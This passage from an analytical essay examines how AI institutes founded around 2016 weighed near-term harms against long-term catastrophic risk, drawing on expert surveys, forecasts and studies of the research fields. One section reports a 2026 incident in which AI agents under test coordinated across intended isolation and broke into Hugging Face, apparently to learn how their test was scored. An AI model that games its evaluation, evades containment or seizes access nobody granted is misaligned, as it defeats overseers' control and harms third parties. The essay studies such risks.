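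A rating of *Rejected in so many words* would be too harsh for AI Now, because Crawford and Calo called thought experiments about driverless cars valuable, though not enough. HAI's rating is the least certain. It fits the institute's founding years well, but HAI has since grown, and some of its many scholars have probably written about moral machines.

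## Whether powerful AI was too distant to plan for

American courts were already using sentencing software in 2016, so someone needed to examine whether it was fair. Nobody had built the powerful AI that worried Bostrom, and many people thought that was reason enough not to study its risks. In their view, an institute with funding for five or ten years should not spend it on a problem that might be fifty years away.

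The founders of the five bodies rarely argued outright that powerful AI was too distant to plan for. The clearest versions of this argument are in two reports from autumn 2016, one by a White House council and one by AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI. The Fund's founders thought well of both the council and AI100.

### Two reports from 2016

The AI100 panel, whose 17 members included Crawford's co-author Ryan Calo, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). The report covered eight areas, including transport, healthcare, public safety and entertainment. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had developed a machine that sustained long-term goals of its own. The report's horizon was 2030, so a danger that might arrive in 2050 was outside its scope.

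In an October report, the National Science and Technology Council said general AI was decades away, according to *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report* (Conditt, 2016). In a passage that MIRI reprinted, the officials described a future in which machines run critical systems and humans are "extinct at worst", but concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

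Besides thinking that powerful AI was distant, the officials thought the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the fears about it were justified. Someone who wants to control a superintelligence in 2060 and someone who wants safe hospital software in 2017 can both ask for research on reliable systems and secure networks. This second reason would hold even if the officials had the date wrong.

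Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought officials at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had also underestimated the scale of AI's impact. They had written that many people compared AI's promise to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Hibbard compared it instead to the first appearance of life on Earth. He suspected that the officials knew better but didn't want to alarm anyone.

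Russell's response to the AI100 panel is more useful because he accepted its main finding. According to an article reposted by the website gotcha!, he agreed that AI was not an imminent threat but questioned whether the panel's outlook was too rosy. The same article reports that Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thought the panel had been too quick to dismiss unforeseen shifts in technology.

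### The case for starting early

Whether it is safe to wait depends on how long preparation takes and how much warning people will get. Suppose it takes 20 years to learn how to control a very capable machine, and experts can see one coming five years ahead. Then the work has to begin 15 years before anyone sees the machine coming. The rapid self-improvement that Bostrom feared would shorten the warning further.

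*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) makes one of the more careful cases for preparing for powerful AI. GiveWell, the charity recommender that Open Philanthropy grew out of, published it. GiveWell's staff admitted that the arrival date was highly uncertain and that the change might be slow. Chess programs, for instance, took decades to go from playing like a good club player to beating everyone. But the staff thought the uncertainty, the plausibility of the danger and the size of the stakes together favoured preparing.

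They had also looked for good opposing arguments by writing to senior computer scientists and attending the Puerto Rico conference. They thought most of what they found missed the point, because the critics were discussing machines with hostile emotions. Russell was worried about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computer hardware to do it.

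If an uncertain date and very large stakes were enough to justify an institute, they could justify one for almost any imaginable disaster, including an alien invasion. The case for starting early therefore also requires a probability that isn't tiny and useful work that people can do in advance. Surveys of researchers provide some evidence about the probability.

### What researchers forecast

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence within another 30 years.

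A larger survey was complete before either of the 2016 reports came out. In May and June of that year, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). GovAI asked researchers a similar question in a 2019 survey that the Fund helped pay for. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes a much bigger repeat of the 2016 survey from October 2023.

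| Survey | Respondents | What the machines must do | Even odds by | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 2% |
| Sandkühler and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Every possible task, better than humans | 2047 | 5% |

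All three surveys gave human extinction as the example of an "extremely bad" outcome. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the mean answer in 2023 was 9%, well above the median, so some respondents were much more worried than the typical one.

Researchers didn't have a firm view of when powerful AI would arrive. In 2016, those who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people in 30 years, and those from North America expected them in 74. The wording of the question mattered even more. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about every *occupation* instead of every task, the answer rose from 45 years to 122, even though the two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is made of tasks.

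Even taken at face value, the 2016 forecast doesn't justify ignoring powerful AI. The same respondents gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within nine years. By this estimate, there was about a one in ten chance that it would arrive during the Leverhulme Centre's first grant, which lasted ten years.

Multiplying a 10% chance that powerful AI arrives by a 5% chance that the result is extremely bad gives a 1 in 200 chance of an extremely bad result. Assuming such a result would kill all 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, the expected loss is 37 million lives. This estimate is crude, because it multiplies answers to different questions and the bad outcome might come long after the AI did. It also doesn't account for whether an institute could have lowered the risk. Still, it is hard to call a risk of that size too remote for anyone to study.

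Grace and colleagues showed the respondents part of Russell's argument, and 70% said that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Yet 63% thought that working on it *now* was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. At the same time, 48% wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority, while 12% wanted a lower one. These answers are compatible because the main institutes working on long-term risk were tiny in 2015.

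The latest repeat of the survey dates from December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### What had happened by December 2026

No machine yet does every task better and more cheaply than people, so nobody can score the main forecasts. The narrower forecasts are easier to check, and those about mathematics predicted much slower progress than has occurred. In 2016, the median respondent thought it would take 43 years for AI to routinely prove theorems fit for the top journals, including choosing which theorems to prove. In the 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published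 an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

The 2016 forecasts for AI research look just as bad. Respondents expected machines to take over the job of AI researcher in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. After reading METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI systems able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive during 2027.

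METR also measures the length of tasks that a model fails half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and as much as 27 hours by that November's report. It was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these are software tasks with answers that a computer can check, so the figure does not apply to nursing or running a company.

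Still, the researchers did not underestimate the pace of AI progress on every milestone or throughout the period. Zhang and colleagues found that the 2016 group had expected about four of the survey's milestones to be reached by January 2022, but only two were. When HAI and Oxford wrote their founding statements, they had no reason from the forecasting record to think that experts were underestimating AI.

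Some forecasters also expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group, mostly young AI professionals worried about the technology, whose median forecasts for tests of AI research skill were mostly right. The people who did well tended to be those who had taken long-term risk seriously.

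Capable AI therefore came sooner than many experts expected, at least in mathematics and software. AI100 has changed its tone. Its third report, from November 2026, found that the technology had "outrun both expectations and governance", according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

Experts still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute this spring gave 2050 as its median date for general AI. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously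 wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive the following year.

### Whether catastrophe is therefore likely

The worriers could be right about how fast AI would advance and still be wrong about its danger, and researchers have treated the two questions separately. Between 2022 and 2023, their estimated date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2023, the same as in 2016.

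Events since then are relevant to the danger itself. In July 2026, some AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

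The incident is uncomfortably close to what Bostrom predicted. The agents had a harmless goal, and pursuing it gave them a reason to seize access that nobody had granted. Before July 2026, a sceptic could call that prediction speculation. But the attack did not damage a society or kill anyone, and a machine that breaks into a company to learn its own score is still far from one that people can't switch off. The incident shows that the mechanism is real, but not that it will end in catastrophe.

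The fears of insiders are harder to weigh. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their strongest internal models, though some think the problem is fixable. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September put AI safety in the spotlight, according to Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026). Coxon warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its race, Chivers reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). These insiders have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they also chose to work at companies whose founders talked about catastrophe from the beginning, so they may have been readier than most to expect it.

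The worry has spread well beyond those companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. We can't infer a probability of extinction from this result, since someone who puts it at 5% could sensibly support slowing down.

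Tests by outsiders with full access to the strongest models would provide better evidence of the danger than waiting to see what happens. A catastrophe would settle the question too late, and a few years without incident would show very little because the next models will be more capable. The danger would look smaller if break-outs became rarer as models improved, including in tests that the models could not distinguish from real work, and larger if developers still could not reliably stop and correct a system that had reasons to resist.

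### Whether a broader mandate in 2016 would have helped

The field's small budgets are the simplest argument that funding work on long-term risk would have made a difference. In 2015, MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell. The $23.3 million that the Fund gave away could have paid for both for more than eleven years. Even a tenth of one donor's money would have been noticeable in a field that small.

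Some early work would also have remained useful, although nobody in 2016 knew what the powerful systems of 2026 would look like. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who were advising Open Philanthropy on science, suggested research on systems that learn people's values instead of having programmers write them down. Companies later trained chatbots on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers, which is a version of this idea.

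But that example also counts against a broader mandate, because the training made chatbots much easier to sell as well as better behaved. Staff at Amodei's company, Anthropic, are among those now alarmed. More money for long-term safety in 2016 might have led to better methods of control, a faster race to develop AI, or both.

The White House's second argument holds up fairly well here. The break-in at Hugging Face was partly a failure to isolate computers from one another, and heavy government investment in ordinary security might have made it less likely. But ordinary security usually defends against outsiders and is less useful against hundreds of agents that cooperate without permission, so that case needed to be studied specifically.

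It is also unclear whether these five bodies were the right ones to do it. A civil rights lawyer at AI Now or a moral philosopher at Oxford could not have built a stronger barrier around OpenAI's agents, but they could have worked on rules. In June 2025, advisers to California's governor recommended outside evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. An institute that had started on such rules in 2016 might have had them ready years earlier, though legislatures might not have passed them before ChatGPT was released.

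The best available test would be to check whether AI companies and regulators now use methods from each of the 37 projects that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015. If most of the projects produced nothing that is used today, a broader mandate a year later would probably have produced nothing useful either. If several proved useful, someone would still have to work out whether the researchers would have done the same work without the grants.

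## Whether present and long-term risks can share one institute

Even a donor who was certain in 2016 that powerful AI was ten years away would have had to decide whether to fund research on it at a separate institute or at one that also studied biased court software, as the Leverhulme Centre did. The choice depends partly on whether present and long-term risks are one subject and partly on whether attention to one takes attention from the other.

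### How the two are connected

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued for addressing present and long-term risks together in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in a scientific journal. Both men had helped to build the Leverhulme Centre, so they had a stake in the answer. They wrote that people often mistakenly see privacy and biased algorithms as entirely disconnected from the risks of AI with broad superhuman abilities.

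They argued that people who worry about the long term should pay attention to the present, because today's research, policies and collaborations could change how things turn out, and that those who worry about the present could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

The reason they gave the long-term camp was path dependence. They warned that today's decisions might heavily constrain later choices, in a line Price (2024) quotes in *Big bang, low bar*. If courts now let a company keep its sentencing software secret, for example, lawyers may find it much harder to demand access to a far more powerful system in twenty years.

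If present and long-term risks affect each other, the researchers who study them have a good reason to read each other's papers, but a weaker reason to share an institute. Sewage engineers have a large effect on public health, but hospitals don't employ them. A joint institute would be justified only if studying the two kinds of risk required some of the same research.

### Four distinctions behind "near" and "long"

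Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate distinctions. Prunkl was then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre. The court software that ProPublica investigated is usually classed as a near-term problem, but it doesn't fall at the near-term end of all four distinctions.

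| Distinction | The two ends | Where the court software falls |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI, or much more advanced AI | Current, since courts were already using it in 2016 |
| Impacts | Immediate effects, or effects far in the future | Both, since a defendant may go to jail this week and the injustice may also deepen inequality for generations |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems, or speculative ones | Fairly certain about error rates, speculative about the effects on inequality |
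| Extremity | Harm on any scale, or mainly very large harm | Usually one defendant at a time, but much larger if a government used such software against its opponents |

Each distinction is a matter of degree. Capabilities and impacts are about time, while certainty and extremity are closer to motives, because they explain why someone picks one problem over another. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the long-term effects of current AI, such as lasting changes in what people expect to keep private. Anyone who sorts problems only into present or long-term is likely to miss these effects.

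They also placed three research groups on a chart of capabilities against impacts. AI Now was in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. GovAI worked mostly on the long-term effects of systems at every level of capability. The Leverhulme Centre covered a much wider range than either.

The four distinctions also help explain some unproductive arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon, and so didn't consider it a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never claimed superhuman AI was imminent. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether the risk was important enough to work on, and whether anyone could usefully do so yet.

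Prunkl and Whittlestone are more convincing about overlap between the two camps than about agreement. They acknowledge that it is hard to work on the most extreme harms and the best-understood ones at the same time, and suggest that this may be what divides the camps. Even a director who understood all four distinctions would still have to decide how much to spend on research into uncertain harms.

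There is still work to do in the neglected area. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing AI could raise or lower existential risks that researchers had already identified from other sources. That subject needs both experts on current systems and people who study catastrophes, so it is a better argument for a joint institute than path dependence.

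### Working together without agreeing

Baum (2018), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wanted people focused on near-term AI and people focused on long-term AI to stop arguing and find projects that both would support. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* calls the two groups presentists and futurists. Some futurists simply want to build machines with general intelligence. Others believe that all lives matter equally, including future ones, and conclude that very long-lasting effects matter most. Baum noted that the same principle leads other people to make reducing racial bias their priority.

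Many presentists have motives that have less to do with ethics. AI researchers are wary of speculation because they fear for their reputations, and because science rewards intellectual merit more than benefit to society. Baum therefore proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who care how it affects people. He rewrote the best-known passage of Crawford's 2016 essay so that the "distraction" was pride in AI as an intellectual triumph instead of fear of superintelligence.

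He suggested three joint activities:

- persuading more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work
- technical research that would make any AI system safer
- policies, and experts in government, that would remain useful as AI changed

His example of the technical research is a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on preventing AI accidents. The paper described the problems using near-term systems, but Amodei thought they applied equally to later ones, and he reported praise from both camps.

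Baum often advised emphasising near-term issues, because researchers and politicians find them easier to accept. Some of the people who got involved might then start to care about future generations. This is sensible politics but a rather unequal bargain, since the presentists would get their programme immediately and the futurists could only hope to get theirs later. "Societalist" is also a very broad term, covering Crawford, Fei-Fei Li and Bostrom, who would each have spent the same grant differently.

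*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) made a more modest proposal, an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The idea comes from constitutional law. Countries with very different philosophies agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas thought the method suited cases where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

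They gave four examples of policies on which both camps could agree: limits on military AI, rules against systems that secretly manipulate people, norms for publishing risky research, and protection against disinformation. The first two follow most naturally from the earlier quarrels. Someone worried about the present could support rules against manipulation because of commercial surveillance, while someone worried about the long term could support them for fear that one generation might use such systems to impose its values on all later ones.

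Stix and Maas relied on three historical cases as evidence that experts have more influence when they are united. Experts on nanotechnology quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set common standards for research on recombinant DNA, and a group of scientists who agreed about missile defence helped bring about a 1972 treaty. These cases can illustrate the claim but can't test it, because Stix and Maas chose them themselves.

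They acknowledged that an agreement without shared reasons may break down when circumstances change, cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy, or produce principles too vague to require anything. They also did not want the camps to merge. Their proposal is therefore a case for a coalition rather than a shared institute, since separate institutes can support the same treaty.

### Whether the division is political

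All these proposals assume that the camps want roughly the same thing at different times. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, make the strongest case against that assumption. They argue that whether researchers and companies call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who wrote that the modern West treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he were all of humanity.

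Silva and Oduro's best evidence comes from AI companies' own safety frameworks, which set out when a company must add safeguards or stop. Most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few have any trigger for racial discrimination, however widespread; the two exceptions they found were NVIDIA's and Cohere's. Timing can't explain the difference, because a model on sale today could both help someone make a weapon and reject black job applicants.

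The companies could reply that their criterion is scale, since a weapon might kill millions, but racism has also harmed whole societies. AI Now's researchers described one case, the apartheid population register, and Silva and Oduro would add slavery and colonialism.

They also used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named black communities. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Several papers found that toxicity filters or alignment training, which are safety measures, worked badly for speakers of African American English, but the researchers described this as an ethics problem.

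Silva and Oduro admit that these figures partly result from their definitions, because their rules usually put social bias in language models under ethics. They therefore checked the vocabulary of each abstract separately, and found that only three of 254 race-focused papers described racial harm in the language of safety.

Another result is stronger evidence against the political reading. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were about keeping AI systems under control, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the safety papers were about models' inner workings, attacks on models or training methods, and 37% described no harm at all. Much of the lack of discussion of race may come from a technical style of research that rarely discusses victims of any kind.

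Silva and Oduro's historical argument is less persuasive. They follow Gebru and Torres in tracing the ideas behind AI safety to the eugenics movement. Even if that history is right, someone can reject eugenics and still worry about a machine that nobody can switch off.

The political disagreement would remain even without the history, and no forecast would settle it. Suppose two people agree on every date and every probability, and must choose between using a grant to lower the chance of human extinction very slightly and using it to free a hundred people whom biased software has helped to put in prison. If one counts expected deaths and the other thinks that society owes most to those it has treated worst, they will choose differently.

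Time has also become a less reliable way to tell the camps apart, since experts in one study placed both kinds of risk in the same five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities.

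An experiment could show how much of the dispute is political rather than factual. Researchers from both camps would divide a fixed budget among real project proposals, then do it again after accepting a common set of forecasts. If the two camps' budgets became much more alike, they had mostly disagreed about facts. Otherwise, they want different things, and a joint institute would need rules for sharing money that don't depend on the camps agreeing on priorities.

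### The distraction argument

Crawford claimed that fear of superintelligence was a distraction, and AI Now's founders carried that view into the institute. The view has had influential supporters. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

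Price, the Leverhulme Centre's first director, objected to the Nature editorial. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a technology that might end humanity, he suggested a crude upper limit of about one in ten million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. By that standard, critics would need to be extremely sure of themselves to dismiss a danger.

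The rule helps decide whether to study a risk at all, but not how much to spend on it. Price accepted that money and time are limited, and thought this favoured a joint approach because separate specialists would work inefficiently. That may be true, but a joint institute can still spend too much on either present or long-term risks.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. The argument's supporters say that talk of extinction produces hype and investment and gives technology executives more prominence, which draws attention away from real harms. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the fear of extinction. More investment doesn't have to mean less attention to harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible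 if people speak only about future systems and explicitly play down present harms, or if executives use the subject to argue for regulating themselves.

### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

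Each person in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, which covered existential risks for one group, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation for another, and AI's benefits for a third. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large the impact would be.

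The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
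| Capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few would look significant by chance, and the adjusted p-values account for this. By the usual standard of 0.05, the headlines made people more worried about existential harm and never significantly less worried about immediate harm. The June experiment also measured capability on a ten-point scale, and neither change on that scale was significant.

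Only the fall of 0.42 points in May favours the distraction argument, and it just misses the standard. It was probably chance, because the larger June experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. In June, each person also rated every statement, rather than one of each kind as in May.

Whichever headlines they had read, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the study to argue that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. That goes too far, since most of the changes in concern about immediate harm were too small to distinguish from zero.

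### What public concern leaves out

The experiments are good evidence about individual readers, but Crawford was complaining about how millions of dollars and many conferences were used. A person can rate both risks nine out of ten, but the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund could not give the same dollar to both GovAI and a campaign against face surveillance.

A doctoral student usually chooses one subject for several years, and a legislature has time for only a few bills on AI in a session, so present and long-term risks can still compete for researchers and legislative time. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage or, for a minister, advisers who all come from one camp. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or". That is right about discussion,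 but budgets often force a choice between the two.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, notes the same limit on the experiments. They provide evidence against the idea that individuals become distracted, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

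Counts of published papers are slightly more direct evidence about institutions, and the best are Silva and Oduro's. In their counts, safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period but stayed at about 5% to 7% of the total. Papers focused on race grew from 17 to 69.

The share of ethics papers did not fall, which suggests that safety was not taking researchers away from ethics on a large scale. Silva and Oduro nevertheless believe that safety has overshadowed ethics through money and political influence. Ethics might have grown even faster without the competition, and paper counts don't show who advises governments. Still, one field's growth is not enough evidence that it has crowded out the other.

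### How separate the two research communities are

AI safety and AI ethics both emerged as fields from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), so they developed alongside the five bodies. Three studies have since measured how separate the two fields are.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Only 609 of these, or 9.5%, contained keywords from both fields. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

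Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two camps. But most co-author networks depend heavily on a few busy people, and the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

In the same data, 51% of authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields somewhere in their work. A keyword is weak evidence of real interest, but the camps seem to share more people than one would guess from the 83.1% figure.

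In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers wrote about each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and used a language model to assess the 3,536 whose full text was available. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

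| How the paper treats the other field | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does not engage with it | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Puts both fields' concerns side by side | 72 | 2.0% |
| Combines them while facing the disagreements | 59 | 1.7% |
| Tries to discredit it | 32 | 0.9% |

Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side, but very few papers in either group did so. The two researchers' ratings agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and better after they had read its reasons, so the figures for the small categories are approximate. This does not change the main result that the two camps mostly ignore each other in their research, whatever they say about each other in public.

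AI safety and AI ethics share problems, including opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance. They overlap most directly in value alignment, where some researchers use safety methods, such as training a model on people's preferences, to study ethical questions, such as whose preferences should count. Others criticize this approach because they doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. None of the 59 papers that combined the fields dealt with protecting models against deliberate attacks, but about a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the other field did.

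These findings suggest that a joint institute should start with value alignment, where philosophers, social scientists and engineers already need one another, and could leave much of the work on attacks to specialists. Housing both fields in one institute would not be enough to unite them. Roytburg and Miller admire the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to unite the fields, but note that even its call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

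The word "safety" is also a poor guide to what a researcher worries about. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review by the same pair, examined 383 safety papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails when its data are messy or unusual. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes machines that resist correction or change their own code.

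This supports their view that safety research is much broader than the fear of extinction. But their search terms, such as "robust", were bound to find a lot of ordinary engineering, and they didn't search the online forums where many people who fear extinction publish. The review describes the literature it covers accurately, but it doesn't represent those people's work. A donor who funds "AI safety" could therefore get research on blurred photographs unless the grant terms are more precise.

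### What grant records could settle

The best test of the distraction argument would use funders' accounts to compare their spending on present harms before and after they added long-term risk to their scope. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on present harms and then starts a $5 million programme on long-term risk. The new programme has taken money from work on present harms if spending on that work falls to $5 million, but not if it stays at $10 million.

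Researchers would need to compare the foundation with a similar one that kept its old scope, because donors may lose interest in a subject for other reasons. They would also need to track which people work on each programme. If the scholars and civil rights lawyers working on present harms moved to the new programme, the work they left could lose expertise even if its budget held steady.

None of the five bodies can provide this test. The Fund's grant to GovAI was too small to have displaced much. HAI's 2020 accounts did not sort research by subject, so they cannot serve as a baseline for its wider scope from 2021. The Leverhulme Trust would have given its £10 million to a research centre on another topic if Cambridge's bid had failed, so the grant probably took no money from AI ethics. Within the centre, though, work on the two kinds of risk competed for posts.

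Until someone collects such records, a donor who wants one institute to cover both present and long-term risks can at least prevent the worst outcome by guaranteeing each a minimum share of the budget. Researchers on both sides could then argue about ideas without fearing for their salaries.

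## Whether donors or founding staff set the scope

A donor can guarantee both present and long-term research a share of an institute's budget only if donors have a say in what the institute studies. It is unclear how much say the donors to the five bodies had. They may have used their money to set the scope, or chosen founders who continued the research they were already doing. Most of the bodies may also have ignored catastrophic risk because other donors were already funding research on it.

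### The case against industry money

Rodrigo Ochigame makes the most forceful case that donors set the scope in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept in December 2019. He had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Joi Ito's AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab and left that August, after Ito acknowledged taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Ochigame argued that a government can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost them little, or restrict and ban a technology. Companies accept principles and mild adjustments but oppose bans. In 2019, for instance, San Francisco banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a weaker law that would require tests for bias. Ochigame thought most well-funded research on "ethical AI" suited companies because it was about principles and adjustments.

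He also traced the organizations' funding and their leaders' earlier jobs. The Fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI, and a former Google vice-president co-directed HAI. AI Now had taken money from Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind.

Ochigame's best evidence is a dispute over software that helps courts decide who stays in jail before trial. In late 2018 the Partnership on AI, an industry group, drafted advice to California on this software. The draft set out minimum requirements for using it responsibly, but Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use it. They urged Ito to withdraw the Media Lab from the Partnership. Ito agreed that the draft watered down their objections, and said so privately to a billionaire, but the Media Lab remained a member.

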